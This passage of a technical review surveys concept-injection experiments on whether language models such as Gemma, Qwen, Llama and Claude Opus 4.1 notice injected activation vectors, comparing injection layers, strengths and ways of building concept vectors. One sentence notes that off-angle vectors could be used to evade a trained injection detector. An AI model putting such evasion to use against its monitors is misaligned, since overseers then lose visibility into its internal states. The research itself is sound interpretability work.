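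Training can also shift an existing range. Weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate at a strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%, but it also made the model incoherent at lower strengths. The measured improvement therefore depends on which strengths are compared. It is 53 percentage points when both models are steered at a strength of 2, but about 26 points when the original model is steered at a strength of 4 instead.

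In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector that they added to Gemma on every trial, with or without a concept vector. They trained it on injections of 400 concepts at strengths from 2 to 5 and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. The leading gate was less active when this vector was present, which fits the idea that the model then needs less evidence to report an injection. Because the training rewarded correct reports, the result shows how much information Gemma can use after training, not how much it uses by default.

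### Can a model tell how strong an injection is?

Differences in injection strength can be present inside a model without showing in its yes-or-no answers. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. It was correct up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Detecting the Disturbance*, by the same group, reports 83% accuracy when the model judged the relative strength of injections, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could do this only for injections in early layers.

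These results suggest that the model has some information about the size of the disturbance and can use it when asked about it. Features whose activity rises steadily with strength, like Gemma's evidence carriers, could provide this information, although those experiments were on a different model. A single "No" at low strength is therefore weak evidence that a model has no access to the injection, because the signal may just have been too small to change the answer to that particular question.

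## Which layer gives the most detection, and why do studies disagree?

Experimenters must choose the vector's strength and the layer where they add it, and published results on the best layer differ widely. The best layer is about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1 but only about a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 405B.

### The published peaks

Lindsey tested roughly evenly spaced layers and described the best one for Opus 4.1 only in words. The layer numbers for the open models are public, but the same number can fall at a different relative depth in each model, so the table lists both layer number and relative depth.

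| Model | Best injection layer | Depth | What peaks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not published | About 67% | Introspection rate (about 20%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 60% | Introspection rate |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 of 94 | 32% | Detection rate (53.9%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 of 94 | 74% | Introspection rate (13.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | 24% | Detection rate (31.7%) and introspection rate (12.9%) |

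The Gemma result comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The Qwen and Llama results come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which averages over strengths and counts only coherent replies. In the other Claude models, the introspection rate typically peaked in the second half of the layers, though not always as sharply as in Opus 4.1.

The Qwen and Llama sweeps locate the peaks only roughly. Between layers 20 and 90, the researchers tested every fifth layer of Qwen and every tenth layer of Llama. If each detection curve has a single smooth peak, the peak could lie anywhere between layers 25 and 35 in Qwen and between 20 and 40 in Llama. Both sweeps may have peaked at layer 30 only because both tested that layer. The Llama sweep also stopped 71% of the way through the model, leaving the last 36 layers untested.

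Injection depth can vary a lot even within one paper. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly injects 60% of the way through Gemma, but it compares prompts on Qwen3-235B at layer 75 (80%) and training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B at layer 25 of 64 (39%). These layers are not necessarily where detection peaks. The Qwen setting is far from layer 30, which is one of several conflicts between studies of that model.

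### Two sets of rates for Qwen

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports two different sets of detection rates for Qwen. In the first experiment, the rate ranges from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. The second experiment tests "priming", which means replacing the model's "Ok." before the question with the name of the injected concept. The unprimed trials in the second experiment should match the first, but the paper reports detection rates of 19.0% to 36.6% for them across layers 20 to 80. For Llama, the two experiments agree.

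The paper does not explain the difference. The second set may count incoherent replies as failures, which would turn 53.9% into 36.6% if 68% of the replies at layer 30 were coherent. But that can only lower a rate, so it can't explain layer 80, where the rate would have to rise from 3.6% to at least 19%. The two sets may come from different runs or different versions of the analysis. Until someone resolves this, the height of Qwen's detection curve and its shape in the late layers are uncertain.

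### Does the choice of measure explain the disagreement?

The studies disagree partly because they emphasize different measures. The best layers reported for Opus 4.1 and Gemma are those with the highest introspection rate, while layer 30 is the best for Qwen on detection alone. Qwen's introspection rate peaks at layer 70, 74% of the way through the model, which is close to the result for Opus 4.1.

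This agreement may partly result from how the replies were scored. Qwen's coherence drops sharply for injections at layers 65 to 75, and the 13.9% at layer 70 is a share of coherent replies only. If half of the replies there were incoherent, the rate would be about 7% of all replies, and another layer might have a higher rate. Lindsey counts incoherent replies as failures, so his curve for Opus 4.1 already accounts for them.

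The same difference in scoring can't explain why Qwen's detection rate peaks so early. Leaving out incoherent replies raises the rate most at layers where many replies are incoherent, and in Qwen those are mostly late layers. Counting incoherent replies as failures would lower the rate at late layers and make the early peak stand out more.

In Llama, both measures peak at layer 30, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its early peak. Injection strength might contribute. With raw vectors, the relative push is larger at layers that separate words more sharply. If that separation grows with depth, a strength that suits layer 30 could be too high for layer 70. Llama's coherence dips for injections at layers 50 to 60, but we can't tell whether the relative push was larger there without the activation lengths.

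There is also some doubt about what these curves measure, because at many layers the steered models claimed an injection about as often when asked about another model as when asked about themselves.

### Detection and identification peak at different layers

Gemma shows the split between detection and identification most clearly, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured forced identification separately. In that test, the researchers wrote the claim of detection for Gemma and checked whether it then named the concept. They injected 500 concepts at a range of layers. The detection rate was highest for injections in the middle layers and then fell, while the forced identification rate kept rising towards the late layers.

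The concepts that Gemma detected more often also tended to be the ones it identified more often, but only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. In other layers, the two abilities were unrelated across concepts. The best layer for the introspection rate, layer 37, is therefore a compromise between detection and identification, which vary differently across layers.

An experimenter who uses a small pilot study to pick the layer where the model most often names the concept will tend to choose one that is too late for detection. If they instead pick the layer with the most claims of detection, the model may usually name the wrong concept there. At layer 30 of Llama, for example, the model named the right concept in about 41% of its claims of detection (12.9% out of 31.7%).

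### Why a late injection can produce the word but not the "Yes"

An injected vector has a direct route to the output, because it stays in the residual stream unless later blocks cancel it. If **u**ₜ is the row of the output matrix for a token *t*, then, apart from the final rescaling, the score for that token is

score(*t*) = **u**ₜ · (*h* + *αv* + everything the later blocks add)

The injection directly adds *α*(**u**ₜ · *v*) to a word's score, without further processing. If the "bread" vector points partly along the output direction for the word "bread", the score for "bread" goes up even when only one layer remains. A late injection also leaves fewer blocks that could dilute or counteract the vector.

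The "bread" vector has no similar link to the word "Yes". In Gemma, getting from the vector to "Yes" requires the evidence carriers and the gates, and an injection after the layers that contain them has no effect through them.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested how much detection depends on each feed-forward block by replacing the block's output in steered trials with its average output from unsteered trials, one block at a time. The block in layer 45 had the largest effect. With the concept injected at layer 37, replacing this block's output reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when copied from a steered trial into an unsteered one. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

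The block at layer 45 still mattered most when they injected at layer 29. If detection took place a fixed number of layers after the injection, we would expect the most important block to move eight layers earlier, so this result suggests that the detection machinery has a fixed place in the network. An injection at layer 50 would come too late to affect this block, though it could still affect gates in later layers.

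The position of this machinery matters more than the number of layers left. Gemma has 24 layers left after layer 37. Llama 405B has more than 50 left after layer 70, yet its detection rate there is only 4.3%, so a shortage of layers can't explain the low rate. Llama's detection machinery could lie earlier in the network, but nobody appears to have looked in Llama for a counterpart to Gemma's layer 45.

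Late injections can still lead to a delayed "Yes". Lindsey found that injecting beyond the best layer sometimes made Opus 4.1 mention the concept without claiming to notice an injected thought, or claim it only afterwards, as in the "amphitheaters" reply. We would expect this if the vector makes the model write a word and the model then responds to that word rather than directly to the injection. The written word passes through the network from the first layer, so the model can use every layer to detect that it doesn't belong.

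Another kind of layer profile keeps the injection layers fixed and tracks how the answer forms from layer to layer. *Latent Introspection* injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and estimated the probability of "yes" at each layer by applying the model's final output step there. The effect of the injection did not appear until about layer 48, six layers after the last injected layer. The difference from trials without injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100%, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the identity of the injected concept peaked at layers 61 and 62, then fell too.

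These figures show where an answer becomes readable, while the peaks in the table show where an injection works best, so the two can't be compared directly. The signal may also exist before layer 48 in a form that the final output step can't read. Still, the figures fit the idea that a report of detection needs several layers of processing after the injection.

### The extraction layer and the injection layer

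Lindsey extracts and injects each vector at the same layer, so his layer curve can't separate how well a layer represents the concept from how later layers process the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have the same problem because they also use one layer for both steps.

A simple model shows how much this can hide. Let *x* be the depth, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. Suppose that the quality of the concept vector rises with depth as *xᵃ*, that the chance of the later layers registering it falls as (1 − *x*)ᵇ, and that detection is proportional to the product:

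*D*(*x*) ∝ *xᵃ*(1 − *x*)ᵇ

This curve peaks at *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the peak is two thirds of the way through, as in Opus 4.1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it is a third of the way through, close to Qwen's detection peak. But *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 also puts the peak at two thirds. The location of the peak depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so we can't use it to determine whether two models differ in how they represent concepts or in how they process disturbances. Real curves won't follow this formula, but they have the same ambiguity.

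To separate the two influences, an experimenter would extract vectors at several layers and inject each vector at several layers. Ten extraction layers and ten injection layers give 100 combinations, and the usual sweep covers only the ten in which a vector is injected at the layer it was extracted from. With the full set, the experimenter can vary the extraction layer while keeping the injection layer fixed to measure how the vector itself affects detection, then do the reverse to measure the effect of where it enters the network.

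The experiment would need two precautions. Activations usually get longer with depth, so a raw vector from a late layer could be very large relative to the activations at an early one. The experimenter should therefore scale each vector to the length of the activation at the injection layer. The direction that stands for "bread" may also change from layer to layer, so a vector from layer 50 could mean little at layer 20. To check this, the experimenter could ask an ordinary question with each combination of source and injection layers and see whether the vector still makes the model talk about bread. If it doesn't, a failure to detect the injection would be weak evidence about introspection.

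As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this grid for the detection question. A simpler, partial test would use random vectors, which have no extraction layer. Injecting the same random vectors at different layers, at a fixed relative strength, would show how the network's response to disturbances changes with depth. However, Opus 4.1 rarely detects random vectors unless they are injected at high strength.

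Some existing results bear on the processing side. Layer 45 in Gemma is important for injections at both layer 29 and layer 37. The researchers also trained a single vector to improve detection. Adding it at layer 29 raised detection across different injection layers without fundamentally changing the shape of the curve. The trained vector seems to amplify mechanisms the model already has, and these mechanisms, rather than the general willingness to say "yes", probably determine much of how detection varies with the injection layer.

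The extraction layer may also matter. The researchers computed the average difference between detected and undetected concepts at layer 37, then computed it again from activations at layer 45, after the model had processed the injections. Both directions made Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts more assertive, but only the one from layer 45 made them sound more surprised. The experiment measured style, not detection, but it suggests that a direction from a later layer can carry information about the disturbance as well as the concept.

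### The best layer depends on the task

The best layer also changes when the model has to do something else with the injected concept. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter asks Opus 4.1 which word it thinks about when reading a sentence, writes an unrelated answer in the model's place, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Normally, the model says it was an accident. If the experimenter injects the "bread" vector over the sentence, before the forced answer, the model is more likely to say the answer was intentional.

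Lindsey measured how much the injection reduced these disavowals across 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was largest slightly past the middle of the network. The layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for the "injected thought" prompt, did not work. He also found no similar effect when he injected the vector over the follow-up question, after the forced answer, so the concept had to be present before the answer for the model to accept that answer as intended.

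This result avoids part of the extraction problem. The test in which Opus 4.1 had to name the injected word or repeat the sentence used the same concept vectors, sentences, injected tokens and strengths, but it worked best two thirds of the way through the model. Because both tests used the same vector at any given layer, the difference in best layer must depend on what the model does with the vector after injection, not on the vector's quality.

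Lindsey concludes that the tasks use different mechanisms. He suggests that attention heads, the parts of an attention block that carry information between tokens, might compare the forced answer with what the model had been about to say. A head can use an injected vector only if the vector is added before the head's layer. If the comparison takes place just past the middle of the model, an injection two thirds of the way through is too late to affect it. This would fit the results, but he did not identify the heads.

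Injections seem easiest to locate when they are made at even earlier layers, such as layer 2 of 32 in *Detecting the Disturbance* and layers 0 to 3 in Zou and colleagues' work. To locate an injection, the model has to compare several places in the prompt, which may require more processing after the injection than answering yes or no.

### Can a model report the injection layer?

In a different kind of sweep, models have to report the layer itself. Researchers tested five open-weight models: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and OLMo-3-7B. They injected concepts at an early, a middle or a late layer, roughly 15%, 50% and 85% of the way through each model (layers 9, 30 and 51 of 60 in Gemma-4-31B). The prompt included worked examples of injections with their correct labels. The model then had to label a new injection, of a concept that had not appeared in the examples.

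The researchers controlled injection strength more carefully than is usual in layer sweeps. They scaled each vector to the length of the activation it was changing. For each model, concept and layer, they also looked for the strongest injection that still let the model answer simple arithmetic questions, and set their strengths relative to that limit.

With enough examples, all five models scored above the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B reached perfect accuracy, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-8B came next, and the two OLMo models did worst. With few examples, all the models except Gemma-4-31B scored below chance because they tended to begin their answers with filler such as "Please" or "Sure" instead of a label.

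High accuracy on late injections doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that they leave too little room for detection. Every turn contained an injection, so the model didn't have to decide whether there was one. It could also have learned to answer "late" whenever it didn't detect an early or middle injection. The same model might not report a late injection when asked the usual yes-or-no question.

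The researchers then injected at layers that had not appeared in the examples. Qwen3-32B usually chose the label that fitted best, except in the first seven layers, where it tended to answer "late" or "middle". Gemma-4-31B separated early from late injections fairly well but seldom answered "middle". The other three models did not generalise to the new layers.

For this second test, the researchers saved computation by reusing the vector and strength limit from the nearest of the three original layers. This partly separates the extraction layer from the injection layer, but it also gives the model another way to find the answer. For instance, an injection a little after layer 9 of Gemma-4-31B still used the vector from layer 9. If vectors from early layers share some feature regardless of concept, the model could have recognised that feature instead of the injection layer. The strength limits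 could have provided a similar clue. Injecting the same vector at every layer, with the same relative strength, would remove both clues.

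## Does it matter how the concept vector is built?

Two methods of building a concept vector can give very different directions for the same concept. In models trained to detect injections, detection ranged from 1% to 96% depending on the method, even when the vectors had the same length. The effect is much less clear in models without this training, because the concept-injection studies do not appear to have compared methods on the same concepts at the same layer and relative strength.

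Most methods of building a concept vector subtract one set of activations from another. The resulting vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets, not just the concept.

### One pair of prompts

The simplest recipe uses one prompt with the concept (*p*₊) and one without it (*p*₋):

*v* = *a*(*p*₊) − *a*(*p*₋)

Lindsey built his "all caps" vector by recording Claude Opus 4.1's activation just before its reply to a prompt containing text in capitals, then subtracting the activation for a control prompt. When he injected the vector, the model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

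Shouting is a sensible interpretation of the vector, since people often write in capitals to shout. But *v* also includes other differences between the two prompts. Text in capitals is rarer and tends to split into more tokens than ordinary text, and it may lead the model to prepare a different kind of reply, perhaps one meant to calm an angry user. With a single pair of prompts, we can't tell which difference the model detected.

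Lindsey calls his examples of this kind cherry-picked because he chose the prompts and strengths by hand. He sampled the replies at temperature 0 (the model always writes its most likely next token) and did not pick among them. He also says such examples were not especially hard to find, since Opus 4.1 seemed best at noticing abstract concepts, particularly ones with some emotional tone. The examples show that detection can happen with vectors of this type, but not how often. He dropped this method for his systematic tests because the same prompt may evoke different concepts, at different tokens, in different models.

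### One word against many

The single-word recipe replaces the control prompt with an average over many baseline words, but the activation for the concept word still comes from one prompt. The vector therefore keeps whatever is peculiar to that prompt, such as how the model splits the word into tokens or whether the word is plural.

The vector may also represent an intention to talk about the word. Lindsey points out, in discussing his forced-answer experiment, that he recorded these activations when the model was about to do so. The "bread" vector may therefore mean something closer to "I am about to talk about bread" than to "bread". In a conversation about something else, the model might notice this intention more easily than the concept alone.

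The concept vector also depends on the choice of baseline words. Suppose activations have only three dimensions, which stand for "food", "physical object" and "specifically bread", and the activation for "bread" is (3, 2, 1). The table shows the vector each of three baseline sets would give.

| Baseline words | Their mean | Vector for "bread" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture and tools | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | 3.2 |
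| Virtues and emotions | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 3.7 |
| Other foods | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |

All three are correct single-word vectors for "bread". The first is mostly "food", the second adds "physical object", and the third contains only what separates bread from rice and pasta. The cosine between the first and second is 0.85 (32°), and between the first and third it is 0.32 (72°). With raw vectors, the push at a given strength is also almost four times as large for the second baseline as for the third.

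Real baseline sets differ in similar ways. About two thirds of the words in the list that *Detecting the Disturbance* takes from Lindsey are plural, such as nebulae, ramparts and dewdrops, and a few are abstract, such as justice and courage. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) used 152 everyday words, nearly all singular and concrete, such as table, hammer and envelope. A vector for "betrayal" made with the second list would probably contain more of whatever separates abstract words from words for objects.

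A larger baseline removes some of this dependence but not all of it. Suppose that the concept word and the baseline words are all random draws from one pool, and that each word's activation differs from the pool's average by about the same distance in an unrelated direction. If we build the vector for one concept twice, with two separate baseline sets of *n* words, the expected cosine between the two versions is about

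*n* / (*n* + 1)

| Words in each baseline | Cosine between the two versions | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 10 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 50 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 100 | 0.99 | 8° |

With 100 words from the same pool, it hardly matters which ones the experimenter draws. But a hundred household objects and a hundred virtues come from different pools, so adding more words to each will not make their averages converge. The first row also shows the weakness of using a single contrasting pair, because two equally reasonable control prompts could give vectors 60° apart.

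### Could the baseline be doing the steering?

Changing the baseline shifts every concept vector by the same amount. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the means of two baseline sets, then for any word *w*

*v*₂(*w*) = *v*₁(*w*) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

In an experiment with one fixed baseline, all the vectors may share a component unrelated to any particular concept. If that component pushes the model towards reporting an injection, the model's reports depend on the baseline as well as the concept.

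We could test this by keeping the concepts and replacing the baseline words. If the model stopped detecting the injections, part of the original result would be an artefact of the original baseline words. If it still detected them with many different baselines, it might be responding to something those baselines have in common, such as all consisting of nouns in the frame "Tell me about".

The doubt applies much more to detection than to identification. A component that is the same on every injection trial can't determine whether the model says "bread" or "volcanoes". But it could raise the detection rate for all concepts without causing false positives on control trials, because the experimenter adds nothing on those trials.

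The shared component seems to be small in Gemma3-27B. For a large set of vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine between pairs is roughly the squared length of their mean. That average is 0.03 for Gemma's concept vectors, so the shared part has a length of about √0.03, or 17% of a typical vector. An injection at strength 4 would therefore contain the shared part at a strength of about 0.7. Gemma seldom claimed an injection even at strength 2, so the shared part would probably have little effect unless the model is unusually sensitive to that direction. An easy way to test this would be to inject the average of all the concept vectors on its own, at the length it has within a normal injection.

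### Averages over sets of texts

A mean-difference vector averages on both sides. If *P* is a set of texts that express the concept and *N* is a set of texts that do not, then

*v* = mean of *a*(*p*) over *P* − mean of *a*(*n*) over *N*

*Detecting the Disturbance* uses this recipe for five abstract concepts, with 20 sentences on each side. For "betrayal", it contrasts sentences like "He betrayed my trust" with sentences like "He respected my trust".

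Averaging reduces accidental differences. If each sentence adds its own unrelated variation, the average over 20 sentences keeps about 1/√20, or 22%, of it. A difference that recurs in most of the pairs stays at full size, and the paper's sample sentences contain several:

- For "appreciation", the contrast to "I think you're wonderful" is "I think you're okay". The vector may stand for enthusiasm as much as for gratitude.
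- For "shutdown", the contrast to "You are about to be shut down" is "You are not about to be shut down". The topic appears on both sides, so part of it cancels. What remains may have more to do with threat and reassurance, or with the word "not", than with shutdown.
- For "betrayal", the contrasting sentences describe loyalty, so the vector probably includes a general move from pleasant to unpleasant.

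Another choice is where to record the activation. Lindsey used one fixed token, while *Detecting the Disturbance* averages over all tokens of the prompt. Averaging can make the concept vector depend on prompt length. In many language models, the activation at the first token has a far larger norm than at any other. Suppose that this activation has a norm of 1,000 and the same direction in every prompt, and that prompts with the concept have 20 tokens while the others have 22. Subtracting the averages then leaves 1,000/20 − 1,000/22, or about 4.5 units, of the first token's direction in the concept vector. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the first token out of the average or by using prompts of equal length.

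*Detecting the Disturbance* uses two methods of building concept vectors, but its main results are averages over both. Besides the five mean-difference vectors, it uses five single-word vectors ("dust", "satellites", "trumpets", "origami" and "illusions") in the same model, at the same layers and all scaled to length 1. The paper mentions three settings in which Llama-3.1-8B found the injected sentence in all 50 trials: "illusions" at layer 1, "origami" at layer 0 and "recursion" at layer 2. The first two are single-word vectors and the third is a mean difference, so both methods can work very well on this task. But these settings are among the best of 770 combinations of concept, layer and strength. Even separate results for each vector would not isolate the effect of the method, because the paper uses one method for single nouns and the other for more abstract concepts.

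### The main axis of paired differences

*Latent Introspection* starts from pairs of prompts, such as "Please talk about cats." and "Please talk about anything.", followed by a range of different openings for the reply. Each pair gives a difference *d*ᵢ. Instead of averaging the differences, the researchers take their first principal component, which is the vector *u* of length 1 that makes

Σᵢ (*u* · *d*ᵢ)²

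as large as possible. This is the axis along which the paired activations lie furthest apart.

This axis is often close to the mean difference, but it doesn't have to be. The average of (*u* · *d*ᵢ)² equals the square of the average of *u* · *d*ᵢ plus the variance of *u* · *d*ᵢ. A direction can maximize this sum because the concept shifts every pair the same way along it, or because the pairs' differences vary a lot along it for some other reason.

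The mean difference between pairs can recover a concept that the principal component of the differences misses. Suppose there are two pairs in two dimensions, where the first dimension is the concept and the second is something irrelevant, such as the tone of the reply. If the differences are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the sums of squares are 2 for the concept and 0.5 for tone, so the principal component is the concept. If the differences are (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), the sums are 2 and 4.5, so the principal component is tone and contains none of the concept. The mean difference is (1, 0) in both cases.

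A principal component also has no natural sign or length. The experimenter has to decide which direction along the axis means "cats" and set the injected vector's length entirely through the steering strength.

The researchers checked their vectors by using them to steer ordinary text generation. The "cat" vector made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B bring up cats unprompted, and the other vectors had the same effect for their own concepts, so the principal components did capture the concepts. This doesn't show that the vectors contain only the concepts. One prompt in every pair names a topic and the other leaves it open, so each of the nine vectors may also encode that the user asked for something specific. Like a baseline offset, this component would be shared by all the concepts, so it could contribute to detection without helping identification. The researchers' control with random noise of the same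 length can't rule this out, because noise lacks both the concept and the shared component. They would need a control vector that contains the shared component but no concept.

The same paper also tests a vector built from the differences between two models' activations on one set of prompts. The second model is a version of Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task, after which it became misaligned much more broadly (emergent misalignment). The vector is the main axis of those differences. Averaged over the prompt conditions, injecting it into the original model raised the probability of "yes" by only 2 percentage points on the introspection questions, but by 16.6 points on ambiguous control questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count this as detection. In one prompt condition, the probability rose by 32.9 points on the introspection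 questions and 0.7 on the controls, but this was one of 24 conditions, so it may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the results reflect how the vector was built or the unusual concept it represents.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but researchers train it to rewrite the activation itself, not a block's output, as a sum of a few features:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*_f *d*_f

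Here *b* is a constant, *d*_f is the direction of feature *f*, and *z*_f is how active the feature is. Most of the *z*_f are zero on any one token. To steer with a feature, the experimenter adds *αd*_f to the activation, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes.

A feature's direction does not depend on a list of baseline words, but experimenters usually still use contrasting texts to choose the feature. With *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of tools for Qwen models, users compare how active the features are on examples with and without the desired property and pick the ones that best separate the two sets. The contrast is then used to select a direction from a fixed dictionary, not to create a new direction.

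A feature can still be a poor match for the concept. It might respond only to bread in recipes, or to baked goods in general. Its label is also a guess about what activates it, and adding its direction may have a different effect than the label suggests. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering quality depends strongly on which feature the experimenter selects. It treats the effect's stability across contexts and its spread to other features as varying between features.

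One advantage of features is that they have a natural scale, because the experimenter can measure how active a feature becomes in ordinary text and inject that amount. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-2-2B to report whether a particular feature was active at a particular token. It then tested the model by switching features off or setting them to their median activity in natural text. Moving a feature from *z*_f to a target *z*\* changes the activation by (*z*\* − *z*_f)*d*_f.

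After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reported natural feature activity accurately but did much worse when the researchers switched features artificially. For late-layer features, at tokens away from the end of the text, its accuracy was no better than chance. It had apparently learned to infer the feature from clues that usually accompany it, such as the wording of the text, instead of reading the feature itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Including artificially changed values in the training improved the reports on switched features.

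So a model can learn to report an injected feature, at least when the question asks about that one feature. This is very different from asking an untrained model whether it notices an injected thought. Tests of that kind with sparse-autoencoder features seem rare. The nearest result in an untrained model may be from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where switching on Gemma's evidence carriers without an injection produced some claims of detection. But the activity levels came from trials with ordinary single-word vectors, so this doesn't test a separate way of building the concept vector.

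### How the recipes compare as steering tools

We can get some idea of how much the recipe matters from ordinary steering, where the aim is to change a model's output. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares three recipes at the same vector length, though in an astronomy model and not a language model. The test was how well each vector could restore an output that had collapsed:

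- The mean difference recovered 64.3%.
- Vectors built from principal components recovered between 68.1% and 73.4%.
- Only two of fifteen sparse autoencoders gave vectors that beat the mean difference, and the best recovered 74.7%.

The sparse autoencoders were also inconsistent. Three that differed only in their random starting point recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. If this holds for language models, a single failed injection of a feature would be weak evidence that the model can't detect the concept, because another autoencoder might have given a better direction.

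But a recipe that steers well doesn't necessarily produce detectable vectors, as Claude's "ocean" reply shows. A direct comparison would have to use the same concepts, layer and relative strengths for every recipe, and test several strengths because each recipe may have its own usable range.

### Does trained detection carry over to other vectors?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made such a comparison, but on models they had trained to detect injections. They fine-tuned seven open models on single-word vectors for 500 concepts, injected about two thirds of the way through the network at the last token of the prompt. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections of 121 new concepts, named 71.2% of them correctly, and had no false positives in 125 trials without an injection.

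They then used other methods to build vectors for the same purpose, and scaled them all to the average length of the training vectors. The classifier methods in the table train a simple classifier to distinguish the concept's activations from the baseline's, then take the direction it uses to separate them as the vector.

| Recipe | Cosine with the single-word vector | Angle | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
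| Single-word vector (used in training) | 1.00 | 0° | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 20° | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 24° | 96% |
| Classifier: logistic regression | 0.86 | 31° | 91% |
| Classifier: support vector machine | 0.80 | 37° | 89% |
| Classifier: ridge regression | 0.70 | 46° | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 73° | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 73° | 3% |
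| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 76° | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 90° | 0% |

Detection carries over to vectors within about 40° of the training direction and almost disappears beyond 70°. Fonseca Rivera and Africa put the boundary at a cosine of 0.6. They report at least 67% detection above it, but ridge regression, at 0.70, reached only 64%. None of the methods for building the vector produced a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so the boundary could be anywhere in that gap. The strong correlation they report between cosine and detection (above 0.9) comes mostly from the difference between the vectors above the gap and those below it.

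Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed the principal component in this table from the activations for one concept under 17 question templates, such as "What is bread?" and "Define bread." Those activations may well vary most because the templates differ. *Latent Introspection* instead used the main axis of differences between prompts with and without the concept, and those vectors could lie much closer to the single-word direction.

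Linear discriminant analysis finds a direction that separates two groups well relative to the spread within each group. It therefore gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little, even if the concept moves them only slightly along those directions. The resulting direction can be good for detecting a concept in a model's activations but a poor match for what the model adds to them when it processes the concept.

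### Angle or strength?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the trained models detect particular directions and do not respond to disturbances in general. Their own mathematical model suggests that strength should matter as well. In it, an ideal detector measures how far the activation has moved along the expected concept vector. If we ignore the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others, a vector of the usual length, injected at strength *α* and with cosine *c* to the expected one, has the same effect on the detector as the expected vector at strength

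*α* × *c*

Gemma 2 9B, one of the seven models, detected 0% of ordinary injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. If the comparison of recipes used this model at a strength of 2, the ridge regression vector would act like an ordinary injection at 1.4, which should give a detection rate between 56% and 94%. The first principal component would act like one at 0.57, which should give a rate near zero. The observed rates of 64% and 1% fit these predictions well. By the same reasoning, the model would detect the principal component at a strength of about 7, where it would act like an ordinary injection at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that someone could use such vectors to evade a trained detector, but this might work only at moderate strengths.

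In an eighth of the training examples, the researchers also injected random vectors of the usual length and taught the models to answer that they detected nothing. After this training, Gemma 2 9B correctly gave that answer for 94% of random vectors. A model trained without those examples, or trained to report random vectors, might respond to a much wider range of directions.

### A trained ability is not the spontaneous one

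Before fine-tuning, none of the seven models detected more than 8.1% of injections, and Gemma 2 9B detected none. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also traced the disturbance from each injection through Gemma's later layers. In the fine-tuned model, the disturbances from different concepts turn towards one shared direction that leads to a report. Their cosine similarity with this direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The original model transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a different direction. Adding the disturbance predicted for the original model to the fine-tuned model did not trigger a report. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing process so that it leads to a report.

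The dependence on angle may therefore be a product of this training. Opus 4.1, which did not have this training, detected negated concept vectors about as often as the originals, although a vector and its negative have a cosine of −1. The leading gate in Gemma3-27B, which also lacked this training, responds whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the concept. A detector that measured movement along the expected direction would miss the subtracted vectors.

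## What makes one vector easier to detect than another of the same size?

With the layer and strength fixed, Gemma3-27B reports some injected concepts every time and others never. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 single-word vectors at layer 37 and a strength of 4, with 100 trials each. The detection rate was 100% for "garlic", 99% for "chocolate" and 97% for "trees", but 0% for "silk", "mirrors" and "irony". A vector's length explains very little of this variation and its direction explains much more, though no single direction accounts for all of it.

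### How widely detection varies

The 500 detection rates have a mean of 38.2% and a median of 30.0%, with 55 concepts at 90% or more and 63 at zero. Chance can't produce this pattern, because if every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, nearly all measured rates would fall between about 24% and 53%. The ranking of concepts is also stable. The prompt gives each trial a number, and when the researchers varied this number from 1 to 10, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with one another.

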